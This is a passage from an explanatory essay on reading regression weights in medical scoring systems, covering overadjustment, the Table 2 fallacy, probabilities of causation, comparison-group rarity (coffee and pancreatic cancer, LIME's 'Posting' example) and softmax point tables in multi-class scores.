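Preeclampsia is dangerous for babies, partly because it leads to early delivery. Yet *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* reports that among 203,990 American births, 12,002 of them with preeclampsia, the death rate at almost every week of delivery was lower for babies whose mothers had preeclampsia than for babies whose mothers did not.

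Comparing babies born in the same week could produce this pattern in two ways. First, early delivery is a mediator, so the comparison removes the harm preeclampsia does by causing early birth. That can shrink the apparent harm but would not normally turn it into a benefit. Second, week of birth is a collider, because other problems, such as infections, also cause early births. A baby born at 30 weeks to a mother without preeclampsia was probably early for some other reason, and that reason may be worse. A model that included week of birth could therefore give "no preeclampsia" a positive weight for death.

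Researchers often pay less attention to this mistake than to missing confounders. *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health* examined 84 reviews. Only four clearly defined both confounders and mediators, and two included a causal diagram. Just over half covered confounding in their formal assessment of bias, but only two covered adjustment for the wrong variables.

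Shimokawa shows that an analyst can make a similar mistake with a variable that is neither a mediator nor a collider. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, a later blood pressure reading may have no effect of its own on the outcome. Including that reading in the model still distorts the drug's weight, because the reading carries information about the mediator.

### Changes that nobody has specified

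A causal effect is the result of a change, so a reader needs to know which change. For diabetes, the change could be preventing the disease twenty years ago or controlling a patient's blood sugar from today, and these could have very different effects on strokes. Body weight has the same problem, because people lose ten kilograms through exercise, surgery or illness, and a single weight in a model cannot be the effect of all three.

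Age is harder still. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) consider the direct effect of age on stroke, which would require people to grow older while their smoking and HIV status stayed the same. They note that nobody could guarantee this for HIV status, and that keeping smokers' habits unchanged would be unethical because doctors should encourage them to cut down.

Researchers can sometimes repair the question by specifying a change. Loh and Ananth (2026), in *Contributions of preeclampsia to preterm delivery*, use a hypothetical intervention that shifts each woman's odds of developing preeclampsia. This is easier to imagine than abolishing the condition, but it still leaves open how a doctor would shift the odds.

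### A model with the wrong form

A model can include the right confounder and still adjust for it incorrectly. Suppose young and old patients stay in hospital one day longer than middle-aged patients, and a vitamin pill has no effect on anyone. A researcher codes the age groups as −1, 0 and 1 and fits a linear regression of extra days on the pill and age.

| Age group | Code | Extra days | Share of pill users | Share of others |
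|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | −1 | 1 | 40% | 20% |
| Middle-aged | 0 | 0 | 20% | 60% |
| Old | 1 | 1 | 40% | 20% |

The average age code is zero in both groups, and a straight line fitted across the ages is flat, so adjusting for age this way doesn't change the pill's weight. Pill users stay 0.8 extra days on average and the others stay 0.4, so the useless pill gets a weight of 0.4. If the researcher had entered the age groups as separate categories, the pill's weight would have been zero.

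*On the role of the design phase in a linear regression* (2025) gives an exact formula for errors of this kind. The formula multiplies the model's error for untreated people at each value of the confounder by the difference between the treated and untreated shares at that value, then adds up the products. Here the model predicts 0.4 extra days for everyone without the pill, so its errors are 0.6, −0.4 and 0.6. The differences in shares are 0.2, −0.4 and 0.2, so the products add up to 0.12 + 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.4. The sum would be zero if the model were right or if the two groups had the same mix of ages.

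Scoring systems are especially prone to this problem because a short list of yes-or-no items can capture little of a curved relationship. They also usually give an item the same points for everyone. If HIV raised the odds of stroke more in smokers than in non-smokers, one weight for HIV could not describe both groups. Westreich and Greenland show that an analyst can add a term for the combination, but the weight on HIV alone then applies only to people whose other values are zero, such as non-smokers. They worry that researchers avoid realistic models because simple estimates are easier to put in a table.

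### The Table 2 fallacy

The premises can hold for one feature in a model and fail for another. Table 2 of a medical paper often lists adjusted estimates for every feature in the model. Westreich and Greenland called it the "Table 2 fallacy" to read all these estimates as the same kind of effect.

In their example, researchers want to know whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke over ten years. Age affects smoking, HIV infection and stroke. Smoking affects HIV infection, perhaps by weakening the immune system, and also stroke. Both are confounders of HIV and stroke, so the researchers include them:

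log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁·HIV + β₂·smoking + β₃·age

If the diagram is right, β₁ is the total effect of HIV on the log-odds. β₂ is only the direct effect of smoking, because part of the harm from smoking comes through HIV, which the model holds fixed. Similarly, β₃ leaves out any effect age has through smoking or HIV. All three weights are causal here, but a reader who compares them is comparing a total effect with two direct ones.

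If an unmeasured factor, such as chronic stress, affects both smoking and stroke, the weight on HIV can still be interpreted causally, because stress is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the model already includes. But stress confounds the relationship between smoking and stroke, so the weight on smoking can no longer be interpreted as smoking's effect.

The weight on age is also wrong, even though stress is unrelated to age, because smoking is a collider between the two. If people smoke more as they get older, a young heavy smoker probably has some other reason to smoke, such as stress. Among people who smoke the same amount, the younger ones are therefore more stressed on average, which raises their risk of stroke. The model attributes some of this extra risk to being younger, so it understates the effect of age.

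As a simplified numerical example, suppose the relationships are linear and every arrow in the diagram has a strength of 1, so that one more unit of the cause adds one unit to whatever the arrow points at. Suppose also that stress and the remaining unexplained variation in smoking have equal variances.

| Feature | Total effect | Direct effect | Weight without stress in the picture | Weight with unmeasured stress |
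|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Age | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Age has a total effect of 4 because it acts by four routes: directly, through HIV, through smoking, and through smoking and then HIV. On average, stress makes up half of the part of a person's smoking that age does not explain. The model therefore adds 0.5 to the weight on smoking and subtracts 0.5 from the weight on age, which gives the last column. Age has the smallest weight there, even though it has the largest total effect. If stress affected stroke three times as strongly, the weight on age would be −0.5.

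The remedy is to fit a separate model for each question. A model with age alone gives the correct total effect of age, 4, even when stress is unmeasured. A model with smoking and age gives smoking a weight of 2.5 instead of 2, because stress confounds the estimate and only data on stress could remove that confounding. DAGitty's teaching page *The Table 2 Fallacy* gives the rule of thumb that at most one coefficient in a regression is usually a total effect.

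In some linear regressions, the weights are causal. Shimokawa proves that this holds for every weight if, for each feature, the other features block all its back-door paths. Each weight is then the part of its feature's effect that does not pass through the other features. The HIV example meets this condition only if stress is left out.

Most scoring systems have no main feature equivalent to HIV here. Nobody chose the other items in CHADS2, for example, to remove confounding between diabetes and stroke.

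### Three million births

Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, measured how large these differences can be in practice. They used records of 2,963,888 single births in California from 2007 to 2012 to estimate how much preeclampsia raises the risk of preterm birth. They first put all the features into one model, then built a new model for each of the other features. Every model also adjusted for the mother's age, race, smoking and body mass index.

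| Feature | Risk ratio in the joint model | Risk ratio in its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Preeclampsia | 4.65 | (the joint model is its own) |
| Earlier preterm birth | 3.56 | 3.91 |
| Alcohol abuse in pregnancy | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| Under 12 years of education | 1.12 | 1.13 |

An earlier preterm birth has a larger risk ratio in its own model than in the joint model because the joint model holds preeclampsia fixed, and the researchers assume that an earlier preterm birth leads to another partly through preeclampsia. The ratio for education is nearly the same in both models. The researchers had assumed that education does not affect preeclampsia, and in the records the share of mothers with under 12 years of education was 23.9% both among those with preeclampsia and among those without it.

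The ratio for alcohol abuse changes most. Leaving preeclampsia out of its model raises the ratio from 1.49 to 1.61, and adding drug abuse then lowers it to 1.15. The joint model left out drug abuse because, according to the researchers' diagram, it was not needed to estimate the effect of preeclampsia. Bandoli and colleagues describe the change from 1.49 to 1.15 as a fall of 23%. But a ratio of 1 means no effect, so the excess risk fell from 49% to 15%, a drop of more than two thirds.

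The new estimates depend on the diagram being right, and the researchers call theirs a teaching example. Preeclampsia in an earlier pregnancy could have caused the earlier preterm birth and also share causes with the current preeclampsia, in which case 3.91 is confounded too. Hospital records often omit alcohol use. They also did not give the week of the preeclampsia diagnosis, which often comes after 37 weeks, when a birth can no longer be preterm. The researchers expect the missing week to make the ratio for preeclampsia too low, but they cannot be sure.

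### When a weight does estimate an effect

Weights can still be causal. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, nothing else affects who gets it, so there is no back-door path. The weight on the drug then estimates its total effect, as long as the model leaves out everything the drug affects. In a logistic model, the size of that effect still depends on which other features the model includes, as in the nausea example.

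Randomisation also helps when the model has the wrong form. If a coin toss had decided who took the pill in the vitamin example, users and non-users would have had about the same mix of ages, and the weight on the pill would have been about zero even if the model had the wrong form for age. *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) likewise relies on random assignment to give coefficients a causal meaning when the linear model is wrong.

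Without random assignment, researchers can still justify a causal reading by choosing one feature, drawing a causal diagram and selecting the other features to satisfy the back-door criterion for it. The assumptions don't have to hold exactly. *On the role of the design phase in a linear regression* shows that the error in the weight shrinks smoothly as the model improves or the groups become more alike, so a nearly correct model of nearly balanced groups gives a nearly correct weight. This assumes that the researchers have measured the confounders.

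The result is a causal estimate for the chosen feature but usually not for the others. Westreich and Greenland therefore suggest that researchers put only that estimate in the table and list the other features in a footnote, or label the other estimates as direct effects. *Common pitfalls in critical care research* agrees that causal studies should not present the other coefficients, but makes an exception for some research on prognosis. A scoring system falls under the exception because its users need the points for every feature to calculate a total.

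### From cause to trigger

Suppose all six premises hold and the exposure is a cause. Whether it triggered the outcome in a particular person still depends on what would have happened to that person without it.

If 4% of people with some exposure get a disease, compared with 2% of people without the exposure, a logistic model would give the exposure a weight of about 0.71. Among 1,000 exposed people, 40 get the disease. Without the exposure, 20 of the 1,000 would have got it. If the exposure never prevents the disease, those 20 are all among the 40, so half of the exposed cases would have occurred anyway.

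Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the remaining half the probability of necessity. It is the probability that someone who was exposed and got the disease would not have got it without the exposure:

probability of necessity = 1 − 1/RR = 1 − 2%/4% = 50%

RR is the risk ratio, here 2. The formula requires that there is no confounding and that the exposure never prevents the disease. An experiment can secure the absence of confounding, but it may be unable to show that prevention never happens. Both columns below describe 1,000 people who would have 40 cases with the exposure and 20 without it:

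| What would happen to the person | No prevention | As much prevention as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Disease with or without the exposure | 20 | 0 |
| Disease only with the exposure | 20 | 40 |
| Disease only without the exposure | 0 | 20 |
| No disease either way | 960 | 940 |
| Share of exposed cases that needed the exposure | 50% | 100% |

A randomised trial would find risks of 4% and 2% in either column. So unless we assume no prevention, the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

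Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a risk ratio above 2 as enough for legal responsibility, because the probability of necessity is then above 50%. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smokers with lung cancer, adds that the person must be typical of the people in the data, and that a ratio below 2 doesn't show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause, because the probability calculated from the ratio is only a lower bound.

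The calculation also ignores timing. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have happened later. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, and his twin dies later in the study. The other pair survives. By the end, one of two people has died in each group, so the risk ratio is 1 and the formula gives zero, although the exposure hastened the only death among the exposed. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* therefore distinguishes the number of extra cases from the number that also includes cases the exposure brought forward.

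The answer also depends on whether outcomes are partly random. Tian and Pearl assume that each person's full circumstances determine whether he would get the disease with the exposure and whether he would get it without. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study outcomes that remain partly random even after one accounts for every cause. If outcomes are random in this way and there are no hidden variables, the exposed patient would have had a 2% risk without the exposure, independent of what happened with it. The probability that he would have escaped the disease is then 98% instead of 50%, with the same data.

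A point in a scoring system often represents a smaller difference in risk than it seems to. In CHADS2, each additional point is associated with a stroke rate about 1.5 times as high, and diabetes adds one point. If diabetes caused exactly that increase, with no confounding, no strokes prevented and no change in timing, about two thirds of the strokes in patients with diabetes would have happened without it.

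The formula also requires the risk ratio, not the odds ratio. In Rudin and Ustun's rearrest score, one point can raise the predicted risk from 50% to 73.1%. The odds ratio is 2.7, which would give 63% in the formula. The risk ratio is 1.46, which gives 32%, and even this figure would be meaningful only if the item were a cause.

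## Positive weights that come from a feature's rarity in the comparison group

Grzeszczyk and colleagues based their warning on features that are rare in the other class. For a disease, that class is the comparison group, the people in the data who do not have the disease. A weight depends on both groups, so a change in the comparison group alone can raise it.

### The weight on one yes-or-no feature

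Suppose a logistic model predicts an infection from a single sign, a cough. Everyone in the data belongs in one of four cells:

| | Cough | No cough |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | a | b |
| Comparison group | c | d |

The model is ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x, where x is 1 for people who cough and 0 for everyone else. It has two numbers to choose and only two kinds of people to predict, so it can match the records exactly. Among people without a cough, the odds of infection are b/d, which makes w₀ = ln(b/d). Among people with a cough, the odds are a/c, so w₀ + w₁ = ln(a/c). Subtracting one from the other gives

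w₁ = ln(a/c) − ln(b/d) = ln(ad / bc)

The same four numbers can also go together by row instead of by column:

w₁ = ln(a/b) − ln(c/d)

Here a/b is the odds of a cough among infected people, and c/d is the odds of a cough in the comparison group. The weight is therefore the logarithm of an odds ratio, the odds of the feature in one class divided by its odds in the other. If s₁ is the share of infected people who cough and s₀ is the share of the comparison group who do, then

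w₁ = ln(s₁ / (1 − s₁)) − ln(s₀ / (1 − s₀))

A higher s₁ raises the weight, and so does a lower s₀. Someone who sees only the weight cannot tell which of the two made it large.

### A rare rash and a common cough

Here are some invented frequencies for two signs of the infection. The cough appears twice, with two different comparison groups:

| Sign | Infected people | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Weight |
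|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rash | 2% | 0.1% | 20.4 | 3.0 |
| Cough, compared with clinic patients | 60% | 30% | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Cough, compared with blood donors | 60% | 5% | 28.5 | 3.35 |

When clinic patients are the comparison group, the rash has more than twice the weight of the cough, even though only 2% of infected people have the rash. The large weight is useful for prediction. If 1% of a population has the infection, about 17% of people with the rash are infected, compared with 2% of people with the cough.

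The rash has the largest weight, but it can't be the main cause of the disease overall. Even if both signs were causes, with no confounding and no infections prevented, the rash could account for only about 1.9% of infections because so few infected people have it, while the cough would account for about 43%.

In the last row of the table, the infected people are the same, but the comparison group changes from clinic patients to blood donors. Blood donors are healthier, so fewer of them cough. The frequency of cough in the comparison group falls from 30% to 5%, and the weight rises from 1.25 to 3.35. If a designer had set one point equal to 1.25, the cough's rounded score would go from 1 point to 3.

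### Weight of evidence and naive Bayes

Bayes' rule explains why a forecaster wants these two frequencies. On learning that someone coughs, the forecaster should multiply the odds of infection by s₁/s₀, the frequency of coughs among infected people divided by the frequency in the comparison group. On the log-odds scale this means adding ln(s₁/s₀), which statisticians call the weight of evidence. The absence of a cough is evidence too, and its weight is ln((1 − s₁) / (1 − s₀)). The logistic weight is the difference between the two:

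| Sign | Evidence if present | Evidence if absent | Logistic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash | +3.00 | −0.02 | 3.01 |
| Cough, compared with clinic patients | +0.69 | −0.56 | 1.25 |
| Cough, compared with blood donors | +2.48 | −0.87 | 3.35 |

A score sheet shows only the last column, because the evidence from absent signs goes into the baseline. The rash therefore looks about as important as the cough does when blood donors are the comparison group. But the absence of a rash barely changes the odds of infection, while the absence of a cough cuts them by more than half.

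The simplest way to combine several features is to add up their weights of evidence. This method, called naive Bayes, is correct if the features are independent of each other within each class. The probability of a whole set of signs is then the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of infection = ln(share infected / share not infected) + the sum of the weights of evidence

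Naive Bayes is therefore a linear model. If its assumption holds, a logistic model fitted to enough data has the same weights, and each weight compares just two frequencies.

### Features that occur together

The assumption often fails. Suppose coughing makes people's chests sore. In both the infected group and the clinic patients, 80% of people who cough have a sore chest, compared with 10% of people who don't. Sore chests are then more common among infected people (52%) than among clinic patients (31%), and a model with this feature alone would give it a weight of 0.88.

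Naive Bayes would score someone with both signs 2.13 higher (1.25 + 0.88) than someone with neither. This counts the same evidence twice, because the sore chest adds nothing once we know whether a person coughs. Among people who cough, a sore chest is equally common in both groups, and the same is true among people who don't. A logistic model fitted to both signs would give the cough a weight of 1.25 and the sore chest a weight of zero.

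So in a larger model, a feature's weight depends on how rare the feature is among people who are alike on the other features. A sore chest is rarer in the comparison group overall, but it gets no weight because it is equally common in both groups among people who cough and among people who don't.

Miratrix and Ackerman (2016) encountered this problem in *Conducting sparse feature selection on arbitrarily long phrases in text corpora*, which uses linear models to summarise documents. For example, they might label every workplace accident report that involves carbon monoxide as +1 and all others as −1, fit a model, and take the phrases with nonzero weights as a summary of what distinguishes the carbon monoxide reports. They consider the size of the weights hard to interpret, so they mostly read the signs.

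A negative weight might mean that a phrase is "conspicuous in its absence" from the reports of interest, or it may only offset a positive weight on a related phrase, as happened with prior convictions and prior arrests. One remedy is to allow only positive weights, which makes the list easier to read. But each weight still describes a contrast with the other reports, so changing those reports could change the list.

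### Weights that depend on a handful of people

When a feature is rare, its weight also depends on very few people. In a study with 1,000 people in each group, the rash would appear on 20 infected people and one person in the comparison group. If a second person in the comparison group had it, the weight would drop from 3.0 to 2.3. If nobody in that group did, the formula would divide by zero and the weight would be infinite.

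The usual standard error for a log odds ratio makes the problem visible:

standard error = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

The smallest cell dominates the sum. The resulting 95% confidence interval for the rash is 1.0 to 5.0, while the interval for the cough, with clinic patients as the comparison group, is narrower, at 1.07 to 1.44.

A cap on the points, such as the maximum of 5 in MISS, prevents infinite weights, and a penalty on the weights can remove rare features. Miratrix and Ackerman calculate how large the penalty must be to drop a phrase that appears in only a few documents, all of them in the class of interest. In the accident reports they analyzed, a weak penalty left the word "lion" in the summary of reports about disease. One report, about the carcass of a mountain lion with plague, used the word eight times. The word also occurred nine times in reports unrelated to disease.

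### Coffee and pancreatic cancer

*Coffee and Cancer of the Pancreas* (MacMahon, Yen and colleagues, 1981) reported a strong association between coffee and pancreatic cancer. It was a case-control study, which starts with people who have a disease (the cases) and compares their past habits with those of people who don't (the controls). The researchers asked 369 patients with pancreatic cancer and 644 controls about their use of tobacco, alcohol, tea and coffee.

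After adjustment for smoking, people who drank up to two cups of coffee a day had 1.8 times the risk of people who drank none (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 3.0). For three or more cups, the relative risk was 2.7 (1.6 to 4.7). Cigarettes had only a weak association with the cancer, and tea and alcohol had none. The two coffee figures correspond to log-odds weights of about 0.6 and 1.0, so a score built from this study might give 1 point for up to two cups and 2 points for three or more.

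The researchers wrote that causation should not be seriously discussed until there were other data. They also estimated that coffee might account for up to half of all pancreatic cancer, according to *Coffee and Pancreatic Cancer*, The Epi Monitor's interview with MacMahon that spring. The New York Times covered the study the day it appeared. MacMahon gave up coffee, partly because he thought the association was probably real and partly because he thought the public would expect him to.

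Martin, in *Example*, a teaching page on selection bias, gives a table for part of the study:

| | Drank coffee | Did not | Share who drank coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 207 | 9 | 95.8% |
| Controls | 275 | 32 | 89.6% |

The odds of drinking coffee are 23 among the cases and 8.6 among the controls, an odds ratio of 2.7. Almost everyone in both groups drank coffee, so the odds depend heavily on the few who abstained. If the controls had abstained at the same rate as the cases, about 13 of them would have drunk no coffee instead of 32, and that difference of 19 people accounts for the whole association in this table.

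So the choice of controls matters a great deal. The cases came from 11 large hospitals in Boston and Rhode Island, and the controls were other patients of the same doctors. According to Martin, most of these doctors were gastroenterologists, so many of their other patients had digestive diseases and had probably been advised to stop drinking coffee. The researchers also left out patients with diseases linked to smoking or alcohol. Smokers and drinkers tend to drink coffee too, so this probably left even fewer coffee drinkers in the control group.

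In a 1985 study, Gold and colleagues found controls from the general population by dialling random telephone numbers. In Martin's table for that study, 84 of 94 cases and 82 of 96 controls drank coffee, an odds ratio of 1.4. Martin presents this as the unbiased result.

So few people abstained from coffee that the 95% confidence interval for the later study's odds ratio runs from about 0.6 to 3.4, which includes both no association and the original 2.7. Also, 85% of the population controls drank coffee, compared with 90% of MacMahon's hospital controls. One might expect the opposite if digestive patients had made coffee drinking unusually rare among the hospital controls. The two studies covered different people, so this doesn't rule out that the hospital controls inflated the original odds ratio, but the later study's lower odds ratio isn't enough to show that they did.

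MacMahon defended his controls in the interview, though he conceded that he had missed the possible excess of digestive patients. He said the association remained when he excluded them, but the relative risks became smaller. He also argued that digestive patients might be the better comparison, since pancreatic cancer begins with digestive symptoms. He added that the interviewers had asked about the coffee patients drank before the illness that brought them to hospital.

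That last point answers part of the criticism, since a patient who gave up coffee because of his current illness would still count as a coffee drinker. But someone with a long history of stomach trouble may have stopped years before the current illness began, and the interview would record him as someone who didn't drink coffee. MacMahon conceded that the risks fell without the digestive patients, which is the most direct evidence that they contributed to the association. He also reported that the association did not disappear, which suggests that they were not the whole explanation.

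He planned a new study with both hospital and population controls, saying that no control group is perfect and that many people in the general population refuse interviews. In 1986 his group published more data in a letter, *Coffee and pancreatic cancer* (Hsieh, MacMahon and colleagues). The risk was slightly higher among the heaviest coffee drinkers, but the results did not support the earlier finding.

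Later cohort studies didn't have to choose controls, because they recorded people's habits first and then tracked who fell ill. Everyone who stayed well served as the comparison group. The review *Environmental Risk Factors of Pancreatic Cancer* describes one that followed 309,797 British women who had never smoked. Those who drank five or more cups of coffee a day had 0.87 times the risk of the reference group (0.64 to 1.18). Among 457,366 American adults, the relative risk for six or more cups was 1.24 (0.93 to 1.65). Both intervals lie well below 2.7. *Coffee Consumption and Pancreatic Cancer Risk*, a meta-analysis of 12 cohort studies with 3.2 million people, also found no significant association.

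### The word "Posting"

A feature can get a large weight because it is rare in the comparison group, even when it is clearly not a cause. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions of complex models. LIME makes small changes to a case, records how the predictions change, and fits a short linear model to the results. The explanation is a list of features with their weights.

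"Why Should I Trust You?" applies LIME to a classifier that sorts messages from two internet discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. The classifier was right about 94% of messages it had not seen before, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

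These figures don't give the frequency in each class, but other records do. A blog post about the method, *LIME*, puts the share at 21.6% and says that only two of the messages were in the Christianity group. Hugging Face's *20 Newsgroups* lists 480 atheism messages and 599 Christianity messages in the standard training set. If the researchers used that set, the counts are:

| | Contains "Posting" | Does not | Share with the word |
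|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 231 | 249 | 48.1% |
| Christianity | 2 | 597 | 0.3% |

A logistic model with only this word as a feature would give it a weight of about 5.6 towards atheism, although only 48.1% of the atheism messages contain it. The weight is so large because the word is almost absent from the Christianity messages. If 48.1% of those had also contained it, the weight would have been zero, without any change to the atheism messages.

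The word comes from "NNTP-Posting-Host", a line at the top of a message that names the computer that sent it. *Moderator Vacancy Investigation* (Bartolich, 2010) records that the Christianity group was moderated, so a moderator had to approve each message before it appeared. Messages sent through a moderator probably lost the line or never received it. If so, the word indicates how a message reached the group.

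The blog post also shows that such a weight describes how a word affects the classifier's output. For one message, a different classifier gave atheism a probability of 0.57. Deleting the words "Host" and "NNTP" lowered this to about 0.31, although the deletion had no effect on the writer's beliefs.

Removing these lines helps only partly. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a guide from the scikit-learn software library, which distributes the messages, says that such lines help to distinguish almost every group in the collection. The library's worked example, *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, fits a linear model in which "keith" and "caltech" are among the five most influential words for atheism, because a frequent contributor named Keith had a Caltech address. When headers, signatures and quoted messages are removed, both words drop out of the top five and the model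 becomes less accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that their classifier relied on the names of frequent contributors once the headers were gone.

### Rarity in the population and rarity made by sampling

A feature's rarity in the comparison group is real evidence, so a weight that reflects it is useful for prediction in the population that supplied the data. Someone sorting more messages from the same two groups should take the word "Posting" into account, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should change the odds.

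A feature's rarity in the comparison group is not evidence against it being a cause, either. If a feature raises the risk of a disease and nothing confounds the two, the feature will be rarer among people without the disease than among people with it, just as a harmless marker can be.

But the objection assumes that the feature is as rare in the population as it is in the data. That depends on how the study chose its comparison group. Many studies choose people by outcome, taking all the available patients and a limited number of healthy people. This doesn't distort the weight if the choice within each group is random, because it multiplies both numbers in a row of the table by the same amount. Grzeszczyk and colleagues, for example, randomly oversampled the smaller class in their training data.

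The share of infected people in the training data affects the model's baseline but not the weight on the cough. Suppose a designer fits the cough model to equal numbers of infected people and clinic patients, when only 1% of the clinic's patients are infected. The weight on the cough is 1.25 either way, but the model predicts a 67% risk for someone who coughs, when the true risk is 2%. Subtracting ln 99, or about 4.6, from the baseline corrects the predictions.

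Choosing people by the feature is more harmful. If people with the feature are k times as likely to enter the comparison group as people without it, the odds of the feature in that group are multiplied by k, and so

weight in the data = weight in the population − ln k

In the placenta example, k was 5 (a half divided by a tenth), which accounts for the weight of −1.6. When k is below 1, the comparison group has too few people with the feature and the weight is too high.

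According to the formula, if coffee had no association with pancreatic cancer, abstainers would have to be 2.7 times as likely as coffee drinkers to become controls for selection alone to produce an odds ratio of 2.7. That is a large difference, especially since the association remained when the digestive patients were excluded. But the 95% confidence interval for Martin's table runs from about 1.25 to 5.7, so weaker selection together with chance could have been enough. The cohort studies give good reason to reject the original estimate, but we can't tell from them how much of the error came from selection and how much from chance.

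A feature can also be truly rare in one population and common in another. Blood centres turn away people who feel ill, so a cough is rare among donors. If a clinic used the weight of 3.35 from that comparison, with the baseline adjusted to a 1% infection rate, the model would predict an 11% risk for patients who cough, when their actual risk is 2%. For the same reason, a diagnosis of schizophrenia can lower a violence score when the comparison group is other offenders. With three or more classes, there is more than one comparison group in which a feature can be rare.

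A designer can check for this problem by measuring how common the feature is among people without the outcome in the place where the score will be used. For coffee, that means surveying the general population, as MacMahon planned to do. His worry about refusals applies here too. If coffee drinkers were more willing than abstainers to answer questions about coffee, k would be above 1 and the new weight would be too low.

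## Scores with several classes: why the sign of one class's points can mislead

A score with two classes, such as disease and no disease, needs only one total, because anything that makes one class more likely makes the other less likely. With three or more classes, each class needs its own total. A user of MISS, the method from Grzeszczyk and colleagues, adds up the points in each class's column and predicts the class with the highest total.

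Their example for heart disease comes from 303 patients: 164 with no disease, 91 in a middle class and 48 with severe disease.

| Feature | No disease | Middle class | Severe disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest-pain type "asymptomatic" | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| Normal resting electrocardiogram | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversible defect on the heart scan | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| No calcified major vessels on X-ray | 2 | 0 | −1 |
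| ST depression below 2.2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline | −14 | −13 | −13 |

A reversible defect is an area of heart muscle that gets too little blood during exercise and recovers at rest. ST depression is a dip in part of the electrocardiogram trace, measured here during exercise.

A reversible defect makes "no disease" much less likely, even though it adds 2 points in the "no disease" column. Someone who reads down that column alone might take the defect for a good sign.

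### How softmax turns totals into probabilities

MISS converts totals to probabilities with a rule called softmax. It raises e to the power of each total and divides the result by the sum over all classes. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three totals, the probability of class k is

p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))

Now add the same number c to every total:

e^(s_k + c) / (e^(s₁ + c) + e^(s₂ + c) + e^(s₃ + c))

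= e^c · e^(s_k) / (e^c · (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))) = p_k

The factor e^c cancels, so no probability changes. If a designer adds 10 to all three numbers in a row, every patient with that feature gains 10 in every column and the predictions stay the same. Only the differences within a row carry information. Dividing one probability by another gives

ln(p_k / p_j) = s_k − s_j

so the difference between two classes' points is a log-odds weight for one class against the other. With only two classes, this is the logistic model again.

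A patient with none of the listed features has totals of −14, −13 and −13. Adding 14 to each gives 0, 1 and 1. Raising e to these powers gives 1, 2.72 and 2.72, which sum to 6.44, so his probability of no disease is 1/6.44, or 15.5%. It is low because having none of the listed features means having an abnormal electrocardiogram, at least one calcified vessel and a large ST depression.

If he also has a reversible defect, his totals become −12, −9 and −8. Adding 12 to each gives 0, 3 and 4, and raising e to those powers gives 1, 20.1 and 54.6.

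| Patient | No disease | Middle class | Severe disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the listed features | 15.5% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Reversible defect only | 1.3% | 26.5% | 72.1% |
| "Asymptomatic" only | 1.3% | 26.5% | 72.1% |

"No disease" gained 2 points and fell from 15.5% to 1.3%, because the other classes gained more.

### The same evidence with opposite signs

The last two rows of probabilities are identical. "Asymptomatic" gives −4, −2 and −1 points, while a reversible defect gives 2, 4 and 5. Both features give the middle class 2 more points than "no disease" and the severe class 3 more, so they are equally strong evidence of disease, even though the points for "asymptomatic" are all negative and those for a reversible defect are all positive.

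Shifting a row changes neither the probabilities nor the number of features, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing one version of the row over another. With points limited to the range −5 to 5, the row for a reversible defect has eight equivalent versions, in which "no disease" gets anywhere from −5 to 2 points. If we combine the versions of every row, including a baseline of up to 20 in either direction, about 1.66 million tables give exactly the same probabilities as this one.

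Grzeszczyk and colleagues print some of these versions themselves, in two more heart-disease tables, one with five features and one with ten. A reversible defect gives "no disease" 2 points in the first table, −2 in the second and −5 in the third. The differences between classes are the same in all three, so the evidence from the defect has not changed, though fitted models can vary for other reasons too.

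The two-class score for diabetes is even easier to misread. Fewer than six pregnancies gives 4 points to "diabetes" but 5 to "no diabetes", so it counts against diabetes. A glucose level of 144 or more gives "diabetes" no points, but it is still evidence for diabetes because it subtracts 2 points from "no diabetes".

A separate score for each class avoids this problem. Grzeszczyk and colleagues also fitted RiskSLIM three times to the heart data, each time comparing one class with the other two combined. In the score for "no disease", a reversible defect and "asymptomatic" both get −2. Because this score has only one column, a negative number always lowers the probability of "no disease".

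The separate scores have drawbacks. They use different features for different classes, their points are not comparable across classes, and their three probabilities need not add up to 100%. They also treat the two disease classes as one, so a weight of −2 divides the odds of no disease by 7.4 for every patient. In the MISS table, a reversible defect divides those odds by 7.4 to 20.1, depending on how a patient's risk is split between the middle and severe classes. For the patient above, it divides them by 13.7.

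### The "asymptomatic" patients had chest pain

If we take the label at face value, having no chest pain is as strong a sign of heart disease as a visible defect on a scan. The way patients were selected could explain this. Detrano, Janosi and colleagues (1989), in *International application of a new probability algorithm*, describe the 303 patients as undergoing angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, at the Cleveland Clinic. Doctors rarely order an angiogram for someone without chest pain unless another finding worries them. The pain-free patients in the data would then be an unusually sick group, even if pain is a sign of disease in the general population.

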